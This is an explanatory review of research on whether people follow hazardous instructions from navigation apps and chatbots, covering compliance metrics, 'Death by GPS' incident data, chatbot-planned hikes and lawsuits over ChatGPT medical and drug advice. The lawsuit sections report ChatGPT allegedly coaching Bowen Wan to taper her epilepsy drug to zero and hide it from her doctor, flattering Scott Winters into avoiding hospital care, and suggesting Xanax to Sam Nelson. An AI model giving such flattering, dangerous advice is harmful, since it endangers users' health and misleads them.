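# Do people follow hazardous instructions from AI systems?

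## What it means to follow a hazardous instruction, and how it is measured

Navigation apps, robots, medical decision aids and chatbots all give people instructions, which are occasionally dangerous. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot that the researchers had secretly trained to give bad security advice on some tasks. One volunteer, who had no experience with firewalls, followed the chatbot's instructions and afterwards reported having "little confidence in their correctness".

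A *hazardous instruction* is advice or a direction from a machine that would probably injure the user or cause serious loss if the user followed it. Most wrong advice, such as a route that adds ten minutes to a drive, is not hazardous. But advice that is fine for most people can be hazardous for a particular user, as when a chatbot suggests a common painkiller to someone who is allergic to it.

*Compliance* is following the machine's instructions, whether or not the user trusts it. A *compliance rate* is the share of occasions on which people who receive a piece of advice act on it, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an occasion. Lit and colleagues had 15 participants, each of whom used the rigged chatbot for two tasks. The same behaviour can be reported as a share of the 30 tasks, as the share of participants who followed at least one bad instruction, or as the share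 who followed both. One participant asked the chatbot only to compare brands of antivirus software, so they never received the bad advice that the researchers had planted and should not be counted as having resisted it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes the bias as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". European law has since adopted the term. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of this tendency.

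A *commission error* is a wrong action that somebody takes because a machine recommended it. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates the two. Students tracked a target on a screen and watched a set of gauges while an automated aid prompted them to press buttons. The researchers told them that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. The aid missed six of 100 events, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six prompts that the other instruments contradicted, and a student who obeyed one made a commission error.

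Automation bias is one of several explanations for compliance, and it fits best where contrary evidence is in plain view. Skitka's students had gauges they could check, but the firewall volunteer had no internet access and no relevant knowledge, so it is hard to call them biased for failing to check evidence they did not have.

### Obeying without trusting

Compliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust, and much of the research literature calls it "reliance". According to *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study that records whether participants follow an AI's advice has measured reliance, even if its title refers to trust. A person can have either one without the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, treats "reliance without trust" as a separate case, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate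 Reliance* that a person may think poorly of a system and still have to use it.

In the laptop study, a questionnaire about trust would have mispredicted whether certain participants followed the chatbot's advice. Some doubted the chatbot but obeyed it because they did not know what else to do. Another gave it a good rating for trust but, after it wrongly advised leaving the drive unencrypted, asked it how to encrypt the drive anyway.

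Measuring trust separately from behaviour takes some care. Lit and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from one to five. When a participant chose three, the researchers decided between "trusted" and "distrusted" partly by looking at what the participant had done. For those participants, the trust score therefore depends partly on the behaviour it might be compared with.

### Intention, report and observed action

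Researchers measure compliance by asking people what they would do, by asking them later what they did, or by watching them.

*Stated intention* is what a participant says they would do. It is easy to collect, and it is often the only option where the act itself would be dangerous. But participants risk nothing by saying yes, and people who intend to act may never do so. The larger problem with hazards is probably that a written scenario tends to reveal the danger when it describes the situation, whereas a real driver at night may not notice water ahead at all. People who say they would never follow a bad direction have usually been alerted to the hazard by the question.

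Self-reported action comes closer to real life. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that used both methods. Participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Right afterwards they said whether they intended to follow its advice, and two to three weeks later they reported whether they had. The researchers warn that participants may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. "Following advice" is also a loose phrase, because someone the chatbot told to walk more can honestly answer yes even if they would have done so anyway.

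Observing what people do avoids most of these problems. In the laptop study, software recorded participants' actions, and the researchers could compare that record with the questionnaire. But one participant tried to carry out a bad instruction, misread the directions and could not finish, so a count of completed actions would put a willing person among those who refused. Technical faults and a power cut also destroyed the recordings of three participants, including the firewall volunteer, so the evidence for that case is self-report.

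*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of real conversations show what users say next but little about what they later decide. A user who types "thanks, I'll do that" has only stated an intention to follow the instruction.

### What to compare a compliance rate with

Suppose 30 of 100 drivers turn onto a flooded road when their navigation app tells them to. Some drivers enter flooded roads without an app, so if 25 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the app accounts for five of the 30.

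A group that gets no advice supplies that baseline. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a fuller design, in which 120 medical students each prescribed drugs for simulated patients with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts. Each student's work with incorrect alerts could then be compared with their work in the other two conditions. According to Skitka's report, people without the aid cannot make a commission error, because the error requires a machine's recommendation. They can still press the wrong button, though, and how often they do is the baseline to subtract from the aided group's rate.

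What a study can show about following advice depends on its baseline. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the control group discussed their hobbies with a chatbot and received advice about them. Comparing this group with participants who received personal advice shows whether people treat personal advice differently from casual advice, but not what they would have done without any advice.

A separate question is whether people are more likely to follow an instruction because it comes from an AI system rather than a person. The cleanest test keeps the wording identical and changes only the stated source. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which participants read safe and unsafe security advice and were told that it came from either an AI system or a cybersecurity adviser. If people follow a dangerous instruction equally often whichever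 source is named, the problem is how they respond to advice in general.

A person's final choice can also be compared with their own first answer. Someone who already meant to do what the AI then recommends has agreed with it rather than obeyed it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. They define the reliance level as Pr(final choice = AI's choice | AI's choice ≠ person's own choice). This requires the person to decide before seeing the advice, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed had such a step. This is a good way to measure reliance, but people often ask a chatbot for help before forming a view of their own, and making them form one first may leave them warier of the advice than they would be at home.

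### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is the difference between how often people follow a machine's right advice and how often they follow its wrong advice. An invented example shows why this difference matters. Two groups of walkers use the same trail app, which gives each group 1,000 directions, 950 right and 50 wrong. In the last row of the table, Group A uses the app again after its maker has added a notice that directions may contain errors.

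| | Follow right directions | Follow wrong directions | Follow all directions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 855 of 950 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 89.5% | 10 points |
| Group B | 855 of 950 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 86.5% | 70 points |
| Group A with notice | 665 of 950 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 69.5% | 10 points |

Groups A and B have almost the same overall compliance, even though Group A follows wrong directions four times as often. The app is nearly always right, so the few wrong directions barely affect the total. With the notice, Group A follows 30 wrong directions instead of 40, but it also ignores 190 good ones. The notice makes the walkers more cautious but no better at telling wrong directions from good ones.

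That notice is a *disclaimer*, a general statement that the system can err or does not replace a professional. A *specific warning* identifies what may be wrong with one piece of advice, for instance that the bridge on this path closed last winter. Only the specific warning can help a walker tell a wrong direction from a right one.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate H is the rate of following right advice, and the false alarm rate F is the rate of following wrong advice. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The ability to discriminate is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the general leaning towards or against advice is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a negative value means a readiness to accept. Group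 A scores d′ = 0.44 and c = −1.06 without the notice, and d′ = 0.27 and c = −0.39 with it. The leaning changes a good deal, while d′ drops slightly even though the plain difference between H and F stays at 10 points, because the z scale stretches out near 0% and 100%. The plain difference is usually easier to read, but d′ is safer for comparing two studies with very different overall rates.

Neither version accounts for how serious a mistake is. Guo and colleagues do, by scoring decisions by their payoffs. They take the rate at which a person actually sides with the machine, calculate the best score anyone could reach at that rate by siding with it on the right occasions, and call the gap between that score and the person's own "discrimination loss". Following one wrong direction off a cliff can then count for more than following many down muddy detours. This is clearly the better principle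 for hazards, though the researcher has to assign a number to the harm each mistake would cause.

### What researchers cannot do

Every experiment in the field removes the danger in some way, because no ethics committee would allow the most direct test, which would be to give people dangerous instructions in their own homes and count the injuries.

Some researchers simulate the danger. The laptop in the study by Lit and colleagues was a virtual machine, a computer running inside another computer, with nothing on it worth stealing. The university's ethics board approved the deception, and at the end the researchers revealed it, taught the participants the correct practice and let anyone withdraw with full pay. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI model to check every reply and replace those it judged harmful before participants saw them. They also did not vary the seriousness of people's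 problems, since doing so "would be ethically very challenging". Their trial is therefore about following ordinary advice, some of it on serious matters. Other researchers ask participants to imagine the danger, as in Skitka's scenario studies about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant.

All this could make measured compliance either higher or lower than it would be outside the laboratory. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that trust requires vulnerability, so a participant with nothing to lose is not showing trust. Such a participant may comply more readily than they would at home, particularly when the experimenter seems to want it. The task sheets in the laptop study instructed people to finish the job "based on the advice" of the chatbot, which pushed them fairly strongly to follow it. But laboratory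 participants are also rested and sober, and they may suspect a trick, so they may be less likely to comply than a tired driver in the rain.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident collections show that people do follow machines' instructions into real danger, and under what circumstances. They cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because nobody files a report when a driver is directed into a river, sees it and turns around. Case reports and lawsuits describe one person's experience in detail, sometimes with the full conversation. But a legal complaint gives one side's account, and a single case cannot show what the person would have done without the machine.

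Controlled experiments can establish cause, and because they record how many people were shown an error, they can measure the share who followed it. But the researchers usually plant the errors themselves, so the results don't show how often real systems make them. Trials that follow up with people weeks later can cover what they did in ordinary life, but they rely on memory. Surveys cover the most people but involve the least checking, and respondents who say they acted on a chatbot's advice may not know whether it was good.

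A system's *hazardous-output rate* is the share of its replies or conversations in which it gives a hazardous instruction. Measuring it requires testing the system. Combined with a compliance rate, it gives an estimate of harm, which provides a basis for arguing about a *deployment threshold*, the level of measured risk above which a developer should not release the system or must change it.

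## Incident collections: drivers and hikers who followed navigation directions

Drivers have followed navigation directions into the sea, into a swamp and onto railway lines, but no public body keeps a record of such accidents. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) checked this with several police departments and two US federal safety agencies for their paper *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. They then built their own collection from news reports, as public health researchers do for rare events such as murder-suicides.

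The researchers searched the news archive LexisNexis for stories in English from 2010 onwards, adjusting their keywords after each round. About 41% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and discarded duplicate reports and the many opinion columns, leaving 158 reports, each of a different incident. LexisNexis returns at most 1,000 stories per search, and 408 is 40.8% of 1,000, so the search probably reached that limit. Nobody knows what fraction of all such incidents the 158 represent.

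Two coders, both trained in geography and computer science, drew up categories from ten of the articles and then coded the same 40 articles to see whether they agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across the categories. This agreement was high enough for them to split the remaining articles between them. When an article gave too little information for a category, they left that category blank.

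### What happened in the 158 incidents

Fifty-two people died, two of them children. There were 45 fatal incidents according to the paper's text and 44 according to its table, about 28% of the total either way. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. More than half involved neither death nor serious injury. For example, one group of skiers set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived at Plagne, 715 km away. The coders graded 39 incidents as little worse than a significant inconvenience, so "catastrophic", the paper's word for the whole collection, is too strong.

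Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and 51 of those involved a single vehicle. In another 31 incidents the vehicle got stuck, often somewhere remote, and 25 were long detours. Seven drivers travelled on the wrong side of the road for some distance, and five trespassed. Lin and colleagues compared the crashes with a representative sample of crashes reported to US police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the news reports but less than 2% of those in the police sample. Newspapers may be more likely to report unusual crashes, but a gap this wide is probably also due to devices sending large vehicles down roads that are too narrow or have too little overhead clearance.

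Many of these people were not following a hazardous instruction. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Navigation devices do contribute to deaths like this, but such deaths are not evidence of whether people follow hazardous instructions.

A digital map stores where a road runs and, separately, details such as its width, surface and height limit. Missing or incorrect details contributed to more incidents than any other technical cause.

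| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 |
| – of these, surface, width or other physical features | 30 |
| – of these, clearance height | 17 |
| – of these, other facts, such as traffic rules, closures and ferry crossings | 17 |
| Spoken or on-screen guidance unclear or too simple for the place | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 |
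| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 |
| Destination placed at the wrong point on the map | 7 |
| Road or other object missing from the map or wrong | 5 |

The causes add up to 120, not 158, because the coders left the other incidents blank. Lin and colleagues' main finding is that missing data on road characteristics contributed to over 24% of incidents. This seems to refer to the 30 cases in the second row, which are a quarter of the 120. The broader category in the first row accounts for 53% of the 120. As shares of all 158 incidents, the first row is 41% and the second is 19%.

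### Whether the driver could have seen the danger

Lin and colleagues did not code whether each driver could have noticed the hazard in time. Their categories can still be used to sort the incidents roughly on this question, because a low bridge usually has a sign, a washed-out road may have none, and a dirt track can be passable until it rains.

The clearest case of a hidden hazard is more recent than their collection. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off a collapsed bridge into a creek while using Google Maps to get home. His family sued Google for negligence a year later, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press. They are also suing the owners of the land, claiming that no sign or barrier marked the gap. According to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*, the state highway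 patrol blamed vandalism for the missing barriers. If the barriers were missing, Paxson had little chance of noticing the danger, and it would be wrong to call this automation bias.

The lawsuit is therefore about what Google knew. Schoenbaum describes emails in the court filing from another Hickory resident, who told the company in September 2020 that Maps was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that Google took no further action. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

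The opposite happened at Fairbanks International Airport in Alaska, in an episode that made the news in 2013. Apple Maps gave drivers a route to the terminal that included the main runway. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, reports that drivers had to pass several signs and a gate to follow the route, and that enough of them did so that the airport barricaded the access road.

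It is easy to wrongly conclude that a driver ignored what was in front of him. ABC7 Chicago's *GPS Misdirection* describes a man in Indiana who was looking at his navigation screen when he drove off a bridge and fell 37 feet. His wife died in the fire that followed. He said that barricades were missing, and the state transportation department confirmed that someone had moved at least one barricade and a warning sign.

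In other cases the route seems reasonable at first and becomes dangerous later. A British couple and their children, one of the incidents in Lin and colleagues' collection, took an unsealed road in the Australian outback because their device seemed to show a large shortcut. Torrential rain turned the road to mud, and they were stuck for four days. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada, which included a barely maintained road. They spent 49 days stranded, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues found that vehicles got stuck more often than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather. People in this position make a series of small decisions to carry on rather than one clear decision to obey or refuse, and by the time the road looks dangerous, turning round may be dangerous too.

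Any estimate of compliance depends on whether the hazard was visible. When it is hidden, people will presumably follow bad directions about as often as good ones, since they can't tell them apart, and urging drivers to pay attention will do little. Only cases with a visible hazard can show whether people are able to distinguish bad directions from good ones.

Drivers who know an area can recognize hazards that others miss. Lin and colleagues could tell whether the people involved were local in 63% of incidents, and 78% of those incidents involved people from outside the area, though people also use navigation more when away from home. The woman who drove into a swamp told a reporter, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* (1991) describes the same pattern in a Berlin trial of an early guidance system. Drivers often disregarded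 its advice on regular journeys, where they had a low opinion of its routes, and relied on it much more in unfamiliar places.

### Simulators and surveys

News reports contain only people who followed the direction, but a driving simulator can also count those who refused. Kennedy (2012), in *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, had 76 people drive to a destination by following spoken directions. The last direction told them to turn left at a junction with a clear "no left turn" sign. Fifty-nine (78%) failed to notice the sign. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. The result suggests that many drivers who appear to have ignored a sign never saw it.

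Kennedy and Bliss published a similar experiment in 2013, which Kennedy and colleagues summarise. The device gave participants five correct directions and then directed them to make an illegal left turn despite clear signs. The turn was made by 79.5% of participants, and 72.7% of those said they made it because of the device, which is about 58% of all participants. The two experiments come from the same university and may share participants, so they should probably not count as separate confirmations.

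This is the closest the driving research comes to a compliance rate for bad directions, but there are reasons to think it is too high for real roads. Kennedy's task required people to follow the directions, nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and an illegal turn is less dangerous than a missing bridge.

Later, Kennedy and colleagues tested whether drivers behave differently when they know how often a device errs. They told 41 students that their navigation aid was 75% reliable on one drive and 95% reliable on the other. Speed, time and success at the task did not differ significantly between the two drives, though the students improved with practice. The experiment is weak evidence that stated reliability makes no difference, because the only direction that departed from the route the students had learned was harmless, and the researchers measured how well the students drove rather than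 whether they followed the aid's directions.

Surveys of driving on real roads mostly establish that bad directions are common. Forbes (2009), in *Behavioural adaptation to in-vehicle navigation systems*, surveyed 872 users of navigation devices and found that some had followed directions that were illegal and potentially dangerous. Bodyshop Magazine's *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers* reports a later survey of 1,601 drivers by the RAC, a British motoring company. In it, 11% said their device had sent them the wrong way down a one-way street, and 19% said it had sent them into dead ends that were hard to reverse out of. The drivers who reported dead ends must have driven into them, but some of those directed down a one-way street may have seen the sign and not turned, and the figures do not show how many did turn.

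Another poll, by the insurer Direct Line and the road safety charity Brake, found that 15% of users admitted making illegal or risky manoeuvres to correct mistakes caused by relying on their navigation device, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell. Some of the danger evidently comes when drivers realise a direction was wrong and try to correct the mistake.

Drivers also follow their sat-nav instead of road signs. Road Safety GB's *Drivers say ‘road ahead closed’ signs are ‘uninformative’* describes an RAC survey in which only 30% of drivers said they always follow the diversion after a "road ahead closed" sign. Asked why drivers might not, 52% said they just follow their sat-nav, while 70% cited local knowledge. Ignoring the signs isn't always foolish, since some of the drivers doubted that they were up to date.

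Drivers describe themselves as fairly independent of their navigation devices. In a survey of 3,000 British motorists that Silicon Republic reported, 83% of men and a little under 75% of women said they regularly ignore their device's directions. Those answers may describe familiar commutes better than unfamiliar roads at night. Stated intentions are no better as evidence. GB News' *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs* reports that 29% of drivers aged 18 to 24, and 40% of those aged 25 to 34, said they would switch off a device that sent them down unsuitable roads, but they would first have to notice that the road was unsuitable. All of these self-reports should be read with caution, because Forbes found in a simulator study of 24 people that drivers were poor judges of how well they had driven while entering a destination.

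### Hikers who planned with chatbots

The problem now extends beyond driving directions to whole mountain trips planned with chatbots. At the end of August 2026, rangers rescued three novice hikers on Mount Shasta in California who had relied heavily on Google's chatbot Gemini for their route and packing. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) gives the local sheriff's account. The hikers left their camp for the summit at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, expecting an eight-hour climb. Hikers who have not reached the top by noon should turn back, but these three reached it at about 7 p.m. and came down in the dark. They phoned for directions, one of them fell and injured his knee, and they spent the night in a steep canyon.

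The sheriff's office said that Gemini had advised the hikers to bring far too little food and water, and called their reliance on it a "critical misstep". They followed that advice, but nothing in the account suggests that Gemini told them to keep climbing for seven hours past the turnaround time, which probably did more to strand them. The account also omits what they asked Gemini and whether they told it how fit they were. The case belongs with the hazards that grow gradually, and only part of it involves following instructions.

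Peterson (2026) collected other cases in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*. One visitor to Mount Shasta pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could. Rangers there also met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map had major landmarks on the wrong side of a neighbouring peak. In British Columbia, a 16-year-old who had planned his hike with Anthropic's chatbot Claude got stuck on a ledge on Crown Mountain, and rescuers fetched him by helicopter. That story spread across Canada and the US because of the chatbot, but the teenager later said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, so the same facts could have supported a story about map apps.

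### The people who turned back

None of these collections counts the people who got the same direction and did not follow it. In Hickory, a resident reported the bad route two years before Paxson died on it. The news coverage is equally compatible with Google Maps having sent one driver a month that way or one a day, to use two invented figures. At one a month, Paxson would be one of about 25 drivers, so about 4% went over the edge, while at one a day he would be one of more than 700, or about 0.1%. Nobody knows, either, for how much of that time barriers were standing.

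Ordinary misdirections far outnumber the incidents that reach a newspaper. East Idaho News' *Majority of Drivers Say GPS Has Led Them Astray* describes a Harris Interactive survey of 2,220 adults, in which drivers who used GPS said it had taken them off track 4.4 times on average. At that rate, a thousand such drivers would remember about 4,400 misdirections, almost 28 times the number of incidents in Lin and colleagues' collection. Most of these misdirections were surely harmless, so the comparison gives no compliance rate for hazardous directions.

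Aircraft and trains carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct accidents. Lin (2021) notes in *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies* that consumer navigation devices have no equivalent, because they are cheap and detailed recording would invade privacy. The companies that run map apps could perhaps estimate how many drivers received a given direction and how many left the route, since the apps track drivers' positions while giving directions.

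News coverage also affects which accidents enter the collection. Newspapers tend to over-report fatal accidents, which would inflate the 28% share of deaths. But when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that they were following navigation directions, so some deaths are missed. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Nearly all the articles (97%) come from five English-speaking countries, so the mix of accidents may differ elsewhere.

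Extrapolating from polls does not solve the problem. Techdirt's *300,000 UK Motorists Say GPS Lead Them Into Danger* disputes a headline that blamed navigation devices for 300,000 crashes in Britain. The Department for Transport had counted fewer than 500,000 accidents of all kinds in 2001, so 300,000 would be an implausibly large share unless it covered many years.

Rescue totals are only a partial check on whether AI use has led to more hiking accidents, because they include accidents unrelated to AI. Peterson reports that the share of Grand Teton visitors who said they used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Yet search and rescue teams in Wyoming, where the park is located, had received 312 calls by late October 2026, a pace of about 385 for the full year, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. Mount Shasta, which averages a dozen rescues a year, was also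 on pace for a typical year. These totals are evidence against a large surge in accidents, but weather and visitor numbers also affect them, and one or two extra rescues because of chatbots would not be noticeable in Mount Shasta's total.

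## Case reports and lawsuits: people harmed after following chatbot advice

Chatbots usually save the whole conversation, so when a user comes to harm, the family or their lawyers can publish it. Readers can then see who first proposed the dangerous step and what the user said when in doubt. The cases below all involve OpenAI's ChatGPT. Three are lawsuits over GPT-4o, a model OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. These cases are better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often current systems give it.

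The chat quotations in a legal complaint are probably accurate, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose them. The complaint's claims about the chat's effects are allegations until a court decides them. Findings by doctors and medical examiners are stronger evidence, though in these lawsuits most of these findings became public through the complaints.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan went on disability leave from Amazon around 2021 and mostly stayed at home because she was afraid of having a seizure in public. By 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese, and told it she saw it as a friend. She once asked whether the two of them could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT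 said she absolutely could and called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard.

In November 2025 Wan learned that Amazon was laying her off, which gave her until mid-February to find a job or leave the United States. She worried that her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech, and in January she proposed to ChatGPT that she lower her dose for job interviews. 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes ChatGPT's reply that this was reasonable and entirely doable in her situation. When she asked further questions, it drew up a schedule of lower doses.

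The complaint says the plan cut her dose to zero within weeks. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a doctor's appointment on 29 January, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. A doctor who knew about the taper could have intervened that day. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, later said that with her history he would not have considered even reducing the dose. But the drug's US label warns against stopping abruptly and calls for reducing it in stages, so a day-by-day schedule may have seemed medically careful to Wan.

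The New York Times analysed the chats and found that she voiced worry about cutting the drug at least 158 times, 凤凰网 reports. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult medical staff, but in many conversations it did not, even when she described disturbing symptoms. In early February she went silent for at least two minutes on the phone to her father, possibly because of a seizure. The next day she described this to ChatGPT and asked whether she would be all right. It told her not to worry too much about her health. In her last days it told her to stay off the drug even if the day was hard. She died on or about 12 February.

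According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies and no other cause explains it. The level of lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range, which is good evidence that she took far less of the drug than her doctors intended. It is plausible that the taper killed her, but this is harder to prove because people whose seizures are not fully controlled, as hers were not, can die this way while taking their medicine.

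Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also allege that its safeguards are weaker in Chinese and that OpenAI gave no warning of this. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI retired that version on 13 February, about a day after her death. No court had tested the claims as of 28 October, when EconoTimes reported on the suit.

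### The man who replaced his salt with bromide

The injury in the 2025 bromide poisoning case is well documented, but the chatbot conversation is missing. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and who soon developed hallucinations. The cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors now rarely see. He spent three weeks in hospital.

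Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* credits the case report to the physicians Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, who published it in a medical journal that August. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes their report as saying that for three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online "after consultation with ChatGPT".

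That wording leaves open what ChatGPT told him, but news coverage was less careful. Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks* states that the AI recommended sodium bromide. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says a newspaper headline sensationalised the case, yet its own summary describes the man as "following AI advice".

Nobody has published the chat, but *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* describes an attempt to reproduce it. ChatGPT offered bromide as a replacement for chloride, but only for cleaning or disinfecting. If the man saw something similar, he applied a correct answer about chemicals to his food. The chatbot's fault would then be that it failed to ask what he wanted the substance for, and he would not have been following a hazardous instruction. The retest is weak evidence, though, because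 a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and the version of the model.

*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service. OpenAI also said its safety teams were working to reduce the risk and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

This is probably the best-known case of someone poisoned by a chatbot's advice, but it is the weakest evidence of compliance among the four.

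### Scott Winters

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes from about a year of conversations between ChatGPT and Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. Winters had been ill since 2022, and several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms before he got a diagnosis in 2024. He started using ChatGPT that June. When he asked in October why his thigh kept going numb, ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By the spring of 2025 it was writing him treatment plans. The complaint alleges that disclaimers like the one in October became rarer the more he used ChatGPT, and supports this with a graph the lawyers made.

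In June 2025 he began to have dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. An ambulance crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure. It said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend" and encouraged him to keep resting in his recliner.

He told ChatGPT, "The people in my church think I'm crazy for not going to the hospital." It answered that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that well-meaning church members did not understand. He also said he had not been able to explain what he was going through to his wife, a registered nurse. ChatGPT replied that explaining it in his condition was "an impossible ask".

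On 13 July he had chest pain and trouble breathing, and he called 911. Hospital staff found large blood clots in both lungs. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had described this as "not something dangerous". He survived, but needed help standing, eating and dressing for several weeks.

The hospital notes quoted in the complaint support part of his case. One doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia, calling it "self-diagnosed from the internet". According to the complaint, the doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he moved so little. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, which complicates the lawsuit's account. If so, he was already seriously ill before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner, and the worst effect of its advice was to keep him from a diagnosis. Both explanations may be true if weeks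 of sitting still made an existing problem much worse.

Winters sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* paraphrases OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT is not supposed to work this way.

### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, alleging that he had followed ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that, according to the complaint, Nelson told the chatbot that the herbal drug kratom had made him feel sick, and it made the dangerous suggestion of taking the sedative Xanax without his asking.

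ChatGPT had also told him that combining sedatives like Xanax with certain other drugs could be dangerous. But Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT never urged him to get medical help. A toxicology report found that he had probably died from a mixture of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Engadget and Bloomberg Law don't mention alcohol in their descriptions of the advice, so OpenAI could argue that he went beyond what the chatbot suggested.

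When Nelson's mother questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he answered that it had access to everything on the internet, so it "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). His parents allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged, as PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had since improved its safeguards.

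### Causing an act or licensing it

A chatbot most clearly causes an act when it proposes something the person would not otherwise have done. It licenses an act when the person already has the idea and the chatbot's approval removes a reason to hold back. Licensing can do as much damage if a firm "no" from the chatbot would have stopped the person.

Wan proposed the first cut herself and had a strong motive for it, so she might have tried a small reduction without a chatbot. It is much less likely that she would have written herself a schedule down to zero and kept to it. She voiced worry 158 times, which suggests she had not firmly made up her mind, and a chatbot that objected would have had many chances to change it. ChatGPT seems to have given her permission to start the taper and contributed substantially to her continuing it.

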